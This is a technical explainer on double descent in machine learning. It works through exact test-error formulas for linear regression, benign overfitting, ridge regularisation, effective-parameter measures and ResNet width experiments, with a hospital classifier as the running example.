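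Loog and colleagues agree that the 2019 findings extend well beyond linear regression, to neural networks and random forests. But the early work also found methods with no peak, such as linear support vector machines, whose error changed steadily. Ordinary training practice can also remove the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers no longer expect double descent when training includes regularisation such as early stopping, which may explain why it generally doesn't appear when they scale up vision transformers. A hospital that stops training a classifier at the best validation score may therefore see no peak at any network size.

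## Why error peaks and then falls, worked out in linear regression

Test error has the same kind of peak in linear regression as in random-feature models and small networks, but in linear regression we can calculate it exactly for every model size. Depending on which features carry the useful information, the model with the lowest test error may be a small one, as classical advice suggests, or the largest one.

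### One fit, one bad fit, many fits

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how much blood each patient's heart pumps per beat from $p$ measurements of a scan, called features. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors over $n$ patients whose volumes the hospital has already recorded, with some error in each record.

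When $p$ is below $n$, there are more records than coefficients, so no set of coefficients matches every record, and one set comes closest. Each coefficient depends on many patients, so the recording errors partly cancel. At $p = n$, exactly one set matches every record, including the errors, and its coefficients may have to be very large. When $p$ is above $n$, infinitely many sets match every record. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero.

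A regression with one patient and one feature shows why error peaks at $p = n$. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the patient's feature is 0.1 and the recording error is 1, so the recorded outcome is 1.1. The only exact fit has a coefficient of 1.1 / 0.1 = 11, so it predicts 11 instead of 1 for a new patient whose feature is 1. Now add a second feature that is unrelated to the outcome and equals 1 for the first patient. The minimum-norm solution divides by 0.1² + 1² = 1.01, which gives coefficients of about 0.11 and 1.09 and reduces their sum of squares from 121 to 1.2. Adding a second patient instead helps in much the same way. If that patient's feature is 1 and the outcome is recorded correctly, least squares gives a single coefficient of 1.10.

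With more patients and features, the smallest singular value of the data table takes the place of the 0.1. It is the least the table stretches any combination of coefficients of length one, and the fit divides noise in that direction by it. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a feature never raises the smallest singular value while $p$ is below $n$, and never lowers it once $p$ has reached $n$. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, by Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, gives its size in large tables of independent random features. Its square divided by $p$ is about 0.17 with twice as many patients as features, 0.09 with half as many, and zero with equal numbers of each.

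### The formula

In their 2020 paper on weak features, Belkin and colleagues turned this into an exact average. There are $D$ features in all, independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance $v$. The hospital fits only $p$ of the features and ignores the rest. Let $s$ be the sum of the squared true coefficients of the chosen features and $u$ the same sum for the omitted ones, so that $s$ and $u$ are the amounts of variance in the outcome that each group accounts for. The expected squared error on a new patient is

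$$
\begin{cases}
(u+v)\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & p\le n-2\\[2ex]
\infty & n-1\le p\le n+1\\[1ex]
s\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+(u+v)\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p\ge n+2
\end{cases}
$$

The omitted features are independent of the chosen ones, so they act as extra noise in the fit, which is why $u$ and $v$ always appear together. The 1 in each bracket comes from the new patient's own noise, which no choice of coefficients can predict.

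Below the threshold, fitting noise in the training records adds error on new patients equal to $p/(n-p-1)$ times the noise variance. The textbook figure of $p/n$ measures this added error on the training patients themselves. It is higher on new patients because some of them differ from the average in directions that the training patients barely covered. With 100 patients and 50 features, the added error on new patients is 50/49, or about 1.02, times the noise variance, compared with 0.5 times for the textbook figure.

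Above the threshold, $n$ patients determine the coefficients along only $n$ of the $p$ directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the components along the rest to zero. The $n$ directions are random, so on average they contain a share $n/p$ of the signal. The fit loses the remaining $s(1-n/p)$, a bias that grows with $p$. The variance, $(u+v)\,n/(p-n-1)$, shrinks as $p$ grows because the same noise is spread over more and smaller coefficients. Adding features therefore increases bias and reduces variance, the reverse of the textbook trade-off. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, attribute the second descent to this fall in variance.

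The infinite error at $p = n$ is an average over many hospitals. Any one hospital would get a finite error, but near-zero singular values are common enough there to make the average diverge. Belkin and colleagues prove that, away from this threshold, the error in the coefficients from one random sample is close to its expected value with high probability, so the average is a better guide to a single hospital's error.

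### Two hospitals with the same formula

In this example, $n = 100$ patients, the noise is $v = 1$ and the total signal is $s + u = 5$. A hospital that ignored the scans and always predicted the average outcome, which is zero here, would have an error of 5 + 1 = 6.0. The table gives the error when the signal is spread evenly over 2,000 features, and when it is all in the first 20 features, which the hospital adds first.

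| Features used, $p$ | Signal spread over 2,000 | Signal in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 64 | 11 |
| 110 | 69 | 13 |
| 200 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The peak comes from amplified noise, as the entry of 69 shows. With 110 of the 2,000 features, $s$ is 0.275 and $u$ is 4.725, so the effective noise is $u + 1 = 5.725$. The fit multiplies this by 1 + 100/9, or 12.1. Bias adds only 0.025.

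When the signal is spread out, small models do worse than guessing without the scans, which gives an error of 6.0. Twenty features, for example, contain only 1% of the signal. Error rises from the first feature, so there is no first descent. Beyond the peak, error falls below 6.0 only after about 1,250 features. The full model has the lowest error, 5.8, but this is only 3% better than guessing. Belkin and colleagues show that for randomly chosen features, the full model has the lowest error whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$, which is 1.05 here. The ratio in the example is 5. If the noise variance were 5 instead of 1, the ratio would be 1, and the full model would have an error of 10.01, compared with 10.0 for guessing.

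When the signal sits in 20 known features, the classical advice is right by a wide margin. Fitting only those features gives an error of 1.25, close to the noise floor of 1. Error still falls again after the peak, but only to 4.5, near 180 features, and then climbs towards the guessing error. With all 2,000 features in use, 100 patients determine only a twentieth of the signal, and the fit loses 4.75 of the signal's 5. The signal's location no longer matters at that point, so the two numbers in the last row are the same.

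Belkin and colleagues call the second way of adding features "prescient", since it requires knowing in advance which ones matter. They associate it with scientific work, where specialists design or curate the features, and associate random choice with machine learning, where features are plentiful and individually weak. In a hospital, a few measurements that a cardiologist already trusts are close to the second column, and raw pixels are closer to the first. The hospital can't determine from the formula or from $p$ which column its problem is in.

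### Features that repeat one another

Both columns assume independent features, and pixels are nothing like independent. Hastie and colleagues also analysed a case in which the outcome and all the features depend on a small number $d$ of hidden variables $z$:

$$y_i=\theta^\top z_i+\xi_i,\qquad x_{ij}=w_j^\top z_i+u_{ij}$$

Here $y_i$ is patient $i$'s outcome, $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$, and $\xi_i$ and $u_{ij}$ are noise. If $z$ were the severity of a few disease processes, each feature would be another imperfect reading of the same severities. New features then help to average out the errors in the readings instead of competing with the useful features. In this model the test error falls steadily beyond the threshold and approaches its lowest value as $p/n$ goes to infinity.

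The linear case that looks most like the published curves for neural networks is one with redundant features. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots double descent for a linear model next to the same shape for a ResNet-18. Each feature in the linear model is the correct answer plus random noise, so all the features carry the same signal. The resemblance makes the network's curve less mysterious, but it doesn't establish that the two curves have the same cause.

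### When fitting the noise costs almost nothing

The full model in the first column has an error of 5.8, of which 1 is unavoidable, 4.75 comes from lost signal, and only 0.05 (100/1,899) comes from fitting the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a minimum-norm fit can keep both added errors small, matching every noisy record exactly and still predicting almost as well as the best possible coefficients. They called such overfitting benign.

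Their answer depends on how much the data vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the principal directions of the features. For the directions after the first $k$, they define two effective ranks, which count how many directions there really are once very unequal ones have been discounted:

$$r_k=\frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

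Let $k^*$ be the first $k$ at which $r_k$ exceeds a constant times $n$. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

$$v\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the error. The first part is the ordinary cost of estimating $k^*$ important coefficients from $n$ patients. The other part is small when the remaining directions, all of low variance, far outnumber the patients. A second requirement protects the signal: the total variance of the features, relative to the largest single variance, must be small compared with $n$.

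A third hospital again has 100 patients, noise of 1, and 20 features of variance 1 that carry the whole signal of 5, but it adds 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.001 each. The minimum-norm fit matches all 100 records exactly, mostly through tiny adjustments to the 10,000 weak coefficients, which hardly affect predictions for new patients. Its expected error is about 1.3, nearly as good as the 1.25 from fitting the 20 useful features alone. In the second column of the table, 1,980 irrelevant features raised the error to 5.8. They had the same variance as the useful features, so the minimum-norm solution spread the signal across them.

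Benign overfitting is therefore possible, but Bartlett and colleagues find that when features have infinitely many directions and fixed variances, the variances must decay at a very particular rate. If the variances $\lambda_k$ are proportional to $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, benign overfitting occurs only for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. It occurs in far more cases when the number of dimensions is finite but very high. Bartlett and colleagues also assume that the true relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that the minimum-norm fit then generally stays a fixed distance from the best linear predictor, even when the variances follow a standard pattern for benign overfitting.

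### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

The peak comes from enormous coefficients, so penalising large coefficients should remove it. Ridge regression, the linear version of weight decay, minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients. For the independent features above, the best penalty is

$$\lambda=\frac{p\,(u+v)}{s}$$

so it rises with the noise and falls with the signal. For 110 features in the spread-out example it is 2,290, and for the 20 useful features of the concentrated one it is 4. The large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues gives these errors once each model has its best penalty:

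| Features used, $p$ | Signal spread over 2,000 | Signal in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.00 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 5.99 | 2.6 |
| 110 | 5.99 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 5.98 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.90 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 5.79 | 5.8 |

The peak of 69 is gone, and the error in the first column now falls steadily. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. If a model of size $p$ is trained on a random $p$-dimensional projection of normally distributed data with equal variance in every direction, and uses the best ridge penalty for its size, then enlarging it never raises the expected error. Random projections spread the signal evenly, as in the first column. In the second column, where the hospital had the useful features from the start, the penalty also removes the peak, but every extra feature still raises the error.

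Hastie and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the usefulness of features declines gradually and the share of signal left out shrinks as $(1+p/n)^{-2}$. Tuned ridge regression then did best near $p = n$, where the unpenalised fit is worst.

Nobody knows the true $s$, $u$ and $v$, so the penalty has to be chosen using validation data. One method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each patient from a fit to all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that for features of equal variance, the penalty it chooses does as well as the best one when $n$ and $p$ are both large. With a few hundred patients the choice will be noisier.

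Nakkiran and colleagues then tried the same remedy on five-layer convolutional networks of many widths, training each for a million steps on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. With little or no weight decay, test error showed a double descent even without added label noise. With the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased. No single value was best at every width, so if a hospital compares a small and a large network at one fixed weight decay, the result may mostly reflect which network that value suits.

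Tuning the ridge penalty does not always prevent error from rising with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-feature example in which the error of the best-tuned ridge fit rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one sample to more than 8.179 with two. One feature has no noise, and the other, which rarely appears, has a lot. A training set that contains both needs a strong penalty for the noisy feature and a weak one for the clean feature, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to both.

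### How much noise there is

Advani and colleagues tested how noise affects the best network size. They used a teacher network with 30 hidden units to label 300 examples with 15 inputs each, and added noise to the labels. They then trained student networks with between 1 and 16,326 hidden units on these examples, adjusting only the last layer, and averaged the main runs over 50 random repeats. After long training, smaller students did better when the signal was a hundredth of the noise, and the largest did best when the signal was ten times the noise. With signal and noise equal, the best size after long training was about 60 hidden units, well below the 300 examples.

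They explain the reversal by splitting the error into parts. A larger student can come closer to the teacher's rule, which reduces one part of the error. But it also fits the noise in the labels, and when the noise is large, this adds more error than the closer match removes. A student too small to represent the rule has a related problem even if every label is correct, because the part of the rule it cannot represent affects the fit much as noise would. The linear formula has the same structure, with $u$ and $v$ added together.

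When Advani and colleagues instead stopped training at the best moment, the student with 16,326 units beat every smaller one at equal signal and noise. In linear models, stopping at the best time gave an error within 3% of that from the best ridge penalty, provided training started from small coefficients. The noise argument for a smaller network is therefore strongest for a hospital that trains until every label fits, and much weaker for one that stops early, though only an experimenter with unlimited test data can know exactly when to stop.

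### What does not carry over to deep networks

The linear calculation treats the features as fixed, but a deep network changes its features while it trains. Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly alter how an exact fit behaves. They connect the linear calculation to deep networks only for lazy training, where very wide networks are almost linear in their parameters. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, theorems about lazy training may explain why very wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

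Even in that regime, the theorem on benign overfitting does not apply. Very wide networks have the many weak directions that benign overfitting requires, but the theorem also assumes that the data have independent components along their principal directions, and a network's features don't. Bartlett and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

The position of the peak does not carry over exactly to networks with several trained layers either. In the linear model each feature adds one coefficient, so the threshold for a single outcome is exactly $p = n$. A network with several trained layers has no such exact count. The peak is also finite in such a network. When Advani and colleagues trained both layers of their student networks, the test error still peaked where the number of parameters was about equal to the number of examples, but it appeared to level off at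 a finite value.

Squared error is another special choice. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) derives double-descent curves for linear classifiers and finds that the location of the peak and the best model size both depend strongly on the data. Together with related work, it shows that the curve also changes with the choice between squared and logistic loss (the two-category form of cross-entropy).

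The minimum-norm rule is the weakest step in the argument. It requires the coefficients to start at zero, but networks start from random values, and even a linear model keeps its starting values in directions orthogonal to the training data. Advani and colleagues found that large starting values raised the test error of networks with more hidden units than examples and did little harm to smaller ones. Hastie and colleagues note that which exact fit gradient descent reaches in a fully nonlinear network is still largely an open question. The formula comes closest to describing practice when a hospital freezes a network and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, because the features are then fixed and $p$ is the number of features.

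## The case that parameter count is the wrong measure

Double descent curves usually plot test error against a model's number of parameters. Some researchers reject that choice of axis, pointing out that adding parameters sometimes lets a model fit its training data more closely and sometimes makes its predictions smoother. Plotting error against a single count mixes the two effects, which can produce a peak even when each effect alone gives an ordinary curve.

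### Adding leaves and adding trees

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent in models other than neural networks, again with 10,000 MNIST digits.

In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to one tree and then averaged more and more fully grown trees. They had to switch because a tree stops growing once all the images in each leaf have the same label. The total number of leaves kept rising, but the model changed from a single tree to a forest at the peak in test error.

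Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. When they fixed the number of trees and allowed more leaves, test error fell and then either rose or levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, error fell and levelled off. Double descent appeared only when they joined the curve for one growing tree to the curve for a growing forest. They could also move or remove the peak by starting to add trees while each tree was still small.

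Boosting gave the same result. Belkin and colleagues had added boosting rounds until the squared training error was about zero, then averaged several boosted models. Adding more rounds eventually stopped helping or did harm, while averaging more models did no harm.

### The hidden switch in linear regression

The random-feature experiment seems to have only one way of adding parameters, which is to add features. Curth and colleagues found a second one in the minimum-norm solution. They proved that when there are more features than training images, this solution gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure:

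1. Without using the labels, find the $n$ directions in which the features of the $n$ training images vary.
2. Fit ordinary least squares with one coefficient for each of those $n$ directions.

Minimum-norm regression can be split into a step that finds directions in feature space and a step that fits one coefficient to each direction. With 10,000 images, the second step never fits more than 10,000 coefficients. Adding features therefore increases the number of fitted coefficients only until the number of features $p$ equals the number of images $n$. Beyond that point, extra features only give the first step better directions to work with.

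To separate the effects, Curth and colleagues kept only some of the directions, starting with those of largest variance. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they kept more directions with the number of excess features fixed. It fell and then levelled off as they added excess features with the number of directions fixed. They produced curves with several peaks by alternating between the two. Some models showed a second descent without fitting their training set exactly, so interpolation can't be the cause.

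This account is compatible with the singular-value explanation. Curth and colleagues measured the singular values of the random features and found that excess features substantially raised the smallest ones.

### Effective parameters on new images

Curth and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the parameter count. Trees, boosting and linear regression are all smoothers, meaning that they predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

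$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\,y_i$$

If each label carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. A model that relies on a few labels has a large sum of squared weights, and one that averages many labels has a small sum. The effective number of parameters over $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2$$

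For least squares with fewer features than examples, the effective number of parameters on the training inputs equals the number of features, $p$. For a classifier that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest of $n$ training examples, it is $n/k$. With 800 training scans, copying the label of the nearest scan uses 800 effective parameters, averaging the labels of the ten nearest uses 80, and averaging all the labels uses one.

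A model's effective number of parameters depends on the inputs used to measure it. A linear smoother that fits every training label gives each training image a weight of 1 on its own label and 0 on the others, so it always has $n$ effective parameters on the training inputs. On new inputs its weights can differ, and they become more spread out as the model grows. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) finds that double descent appears only in error on new inputs. Early statisticians often measured error at the training inputs with fresh labels, where every model that fits all the training labels does equally well, so they could not have seen a second descent.

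In all three experiments, the effective number of parameters on test images rose until the switch and then fell. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped. They got similar results with house numbers and small photographs.

In the linear regression example with 100 patients, the effective number of parameters on new patients averages $100p/(99-p)$ below the threshold and $100^2/(p-101)$ above it. The table lists models by this number and gives their expected errors when the signal is spread evenly over 2,000 features and when it is in the first 20.

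| Features used, $p$ | Effective parameters on new patients | Error, signal spread over 2,000 | Error, signal in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 25 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 101 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 102 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 64 | 11 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 69 | 13 |

When the signal is spread out, error rises steadily with the effective number of parameters and peaks where that number is highest. When the signal is in 20 features, the errors roughly follow a U with its lowest point at 25. The U is rough because the measure captures only variance. The models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same effective number, but the 200-feature model makes more than twice the error because it loses half the signal.

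*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) measures a model's complexity by the number of features ordinary least squares would need to have the same gap between training and test error. One version of the measure includes bias as well as variance. In an example with 100 samples and up to 300 features, every model past the interpolation threshold had the same complexity as a smaller one, and the best predictor had fairly low complexity. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the norm of the coefficients instead and found that double descent disappears in linear and random-feature models. But two models with the same norm can still have different errors, with the overparameterised one doing better, and the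 paper does not claim that the norm is the best measure.

Neural networks are harder to treat this way because their predictions aren't weighted sums of labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximated them by treating each small training step as linear and summing the steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks widened past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images. This extends the result to networks that train all their parameters, though only to small ones trained with squared loss.

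### Flexible models that prefer simple answers

Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that a model of any size can do well if it is biased toward simple solutions. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. A hard restriction, such as using a smaller network, makes some solutions impossible, whereas a soft bias allows them but favors simpler ones unless the data require otherwise.

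Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. Training minimises

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_{j}\gamma^{j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient on $x^{10}$ costs 512 times as much as the same coefficient on $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is close to a straight line even when the model includes powers up to 15. If the data are complicated, it can use the higher powers. In Wilson's tests on three problems, averaged over 100 fits, this polynomial did as well as or better than an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15 at every training set size.

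This kind of model can also fit pure noise, so it behaves like the networks that fitted random labels. The VC dimension can't explain why such a model does well on real data, because it measures everything the model could fit. Wilson turns to an older type of guarantee that gives each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before anyone sees the data, with weights summing to at most one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

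$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound on the gap between training and test error depends on the prior weight $P(h)$ of the model $h$ that training finds, not on how many other models were possible. A natural choice is to give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a trained network compresses to $C$ bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C\ln 2+2\ln C$. A network that has learned a real pattern may compress well, while one that has memorised random labels has to store them. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a range of good parameter settings. If many nearby settings work equally well, each parameter can be specified less precisely, which saves bits.

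These guarantees can be informative for large networks. Wilson cites a 95%-confidence bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters. The guarantees are much weaker with little data. Under the formula above, keeping the gap between training and test error within ten points at 95% confidence allows about 1,400 bits for 50,000 images, but only 11 bits for 800 scans. Eleven bits can distinguish 2,048 models, far too few to describe a useful image classifier from scratch. Compressibility describes complexity better than parameter count does, but this simple bound is too weak to guarantee that a hospital's network will work.

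### Width, depth and sharp directions

Wilson's ResNet-18 example comes from earlier work by Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They measured effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ describe how sharply the training loss curves in different directions around the trained parameters, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A direction with $\lambda_i$ much larger than $\alpha$ adds about 1 and a nearly flat direction adds about 0. If three directions have values of 100, 100 and 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 1, the effective dimensionality is about 2.

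Maddox and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and its test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the training loss was low, effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss, even though they calculated it from the training data alone. Wilson shows the same pattern in a linear model with redundant features. As features are added, the signal spreads over more of them and the data determine each coefficient less precisely. For networks, Wilson argues that flat solutions take up a growing share of the possible parameter settings as networks grow, so training finds them more easily. It is still unclear why larger networks seem more biased toward simple solutions.

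Curth and colleagues dispute the use of effective dimensionality for linear regression. Without a ridge penalty, $\alpha$ goes to zero and the effective dimensionality becomes the smaller of $n$ and $p$. Past the interpolation threshold, it stays at $n$ while test error falls. Wilson's explanation therefore depends on a positive $\alpha$, and the value chosen affects which directions count toward the effective dimensionality.

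Comparing width and depth gives more direct evidence against counting parameters. Maddox and colleagues trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-100. Among networks with about the same number of parameters, wide, shallow ones could reach a low training loss and still have a high test loss. Deeper ones had lower effective dimensionality and did better. A hospital comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-101 is changing depth as well as size, so it can't predict how they will perform from parameter counts alone.

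### Whether the peak matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent rarely matters in real applications because ordinary regularisation hides it, as the best ridge penalty does in linear regression. They also note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models.

Results from language models are weak evidence about a hospital's image classifiers, though. Wilson notes that many language models are not overparameterised, because their training sets are so large. They may never come near the interpolation threshold, whereas a hospital's classifiers are probably far past it.

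Jeffares and van der Schaar still think double descent is worth studying as a test of general theories, such as the textbook trade-off. Research on it has also led to new ways to set learning rates for different layers and to the effective parameter measure for networks.

### When the peak remains

Plotting test error against a better measure of complexity than parameter count doesn't change the error, so a researcher who widens a network without regularisation can still pass through a peak. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) describes double descent as robust across tasks, architectures and optimisation methods, and strongest when training labels are noisy. Nakkiran and colleagues also found it in convolutional networks trained with weak weight decay. Hospitals often have noisy labels, and with few validation scans they may struggle to tune regularisation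 well enough to avoid the peak.

The curve also has no universal shape. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, it depends on noise, signal strength, features, optimiser and regularisation, and larger models don't always do better. Someone who rejects parameter count therefore still needs to know these factors.

### Measures that come after training

The alternative measures are also hard to use for choosing a network before training. Effective dimensionality requires the trained parameters. The method of Jeffares and colleagues requires gradients for every training and test image at every training step, which takes more computation than ordinary training. Patil and colleagues estimate their measure from the model's prediction error, obtained by a method such as cross-validation, so a hospital would already have the error estimate it wanted. Measuring effective model complexity, which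 *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of samples a training procedure can fit with about zero error, also requires training runs.

It is also easy to find a measure that matches a known curve. In a parody, Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded a network's parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance in a published example of double descent. Since a prime count is not a sensible basis for choosing a network, a measure has to predict results it wasn't designed to explain.

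In one small test of effective parameters, Curth and colleagues trained gradient boosting models with different tree sizes and learning rates, and kept those that reached about zero training error. Among these, the model with the fewest effective parameters on the test images had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that didn't interpolate, which they had picked using the test labels. Choosing a model by its effective parameters requires no labels for the test images, so it could suit a hospital with many unlabelled scans. Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only boosting.

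The hospital can't use effective dimensionality to choose between different network designs, such as a convolutional network and a vision transformer, even after training both. Maddox and colleagues compare it only between models with the same parameterisation, because rescaling a network's parameters can change the measure without changing any of the network's predictions.

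## Where the peak lies for image classifiers, and whether small datasets come near it

Because of double descent, practitioners have reason to avoid networks that can only just fit their training data. Whether a hospital is likely to train such a network depends on where the peak lies for deep convolutional networks. Belkin and colleagues did not test these networks, but Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) did in *Deep Double Descent*, and most later work on the question starts from their experiments.

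### Widening a ResNet-18

Nakkiran and colleagues varied only the width of ResNet-18, which is the number of filters (sliding grids of multipliers) in each layer. The network's four blocks have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters, and the standard version has $k = 64$. They trained networks with $k$ up to 64 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training photographs. Training lasted up to 4,000 passes over the data, 160 times as many as in the dementia study, and used random crops and flips but no weight decay or dropout. In some runs, they gave 5% to 20% of the training images a random wrong label and kept those labels fixed throughout.

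When 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, test error fell, rose and fell again as the network got wider. It peaked where the network was just wide enough to reach zero training error.

Without label noise, there is no peak on CIFAR-10, only a plateau around the interpolation threshold where widening the network stops helping for a while. CIFAR-100 has a peak even without label noise, both for ResNet-18 and for a simpler five-layer convolutional network. It has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10 and 500 training images per category instead of 5,000. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for this kind of difficulty. They think the peak depends on how poorly the true labelling suits the functions the network can represent, and that random errors are a convenient way to make that fit worse. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern, describes the peak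 without label noise as smaller and easy to miss.

The blogger stpn repeated part of the experiment with seven widths, as a learning exercise, in *Reproducing deep double descent*. There was no peak on clean labels. With 10% label noise, widths 8 and 16 did worse than width 4, and the standard width of 64 did best. A convolutional network's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so the standard ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, is about 16 times the size of the width-16 network and 64 times the size of the width-8 one. This is a single informal run, but it suggests that an ordinary ResNet-18 is well past the peak even with 50,000 training images.

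### How much a training procedure can fit

Parameter count can't explain why label noise moves the peak, since noise leaves the network as it was. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure the whole training procedure $T$, meaning the network together with its optimiser, its number of training steps and its regularisation. The effective model complexity of $T$ is the largest number of training images on which it reaches about zero training error:

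$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ labelled images from the population $D$, $T(S)$ is the network trained on it, and $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is that network's error on the same sample. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a small number. "Deep Double Descent" uses 0.1 and acknowledges that there was no principled way to choose it.

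Their hypothesis depends on how this number compares with the size of the training set, $n$. If the effective model complexity is well below $n$, the procedure is underparameterised, and any change that raises its complexity lowers test error. If it is well above $n$, the procedure is overparameterised, and any increase again lowers test error. When the two are about equal, the procedure is critically parameterised, and an increase may lower or raise test error.

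The hypothesis is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues do not define "well below" or "well above", and they say the width of the critical interval depends on the data and training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because someone who finds an odd result at any model size can attribute it to the critical regime unless they also measure the training error.

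Still, the hypothesis correctly predicts which way the peak moves. More training images move it towards larger networks, because a network must be larger to fit them. Wrong labels do the same, and so does data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image that the network must also fit. Longer training raises the effective model complexity, so it moves the peak towards smaller networks.

### Training longer, and training on more images

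Since complexity rises with training time, a large network can cross the critical regime during training. With noisy labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error in sufficiently large networks fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which only just reach zero training error, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve and was lowest if training stopped early. The smallest networks improved throughout training.

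Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, found double descent in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Test error reached its minimum at about the 12th pass through the training data, rose until about pass 41, then declined until pass 1,000 but stayed above its first minimum. There was no such rise with clean labels. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found cases with 10% label noise where the final error was lower than the first minimum.

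Early stopping mostly hides the peak, because training that ends before the network fits the training set never reaches the threshold. The exception in the experiments was ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-100, where test error still peaked as width increased when every network stopped at its best epoch.

Extra training data lowers the curve of test error against model size and moves its peak to the right. For networks just to the right of the old peak, these effects can cancel. With five-layer networks on noisy CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of widths where twice as many images did not help, and a range where four times as many did not help. In machine translation, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data do harm when they stopped training at the best moment.

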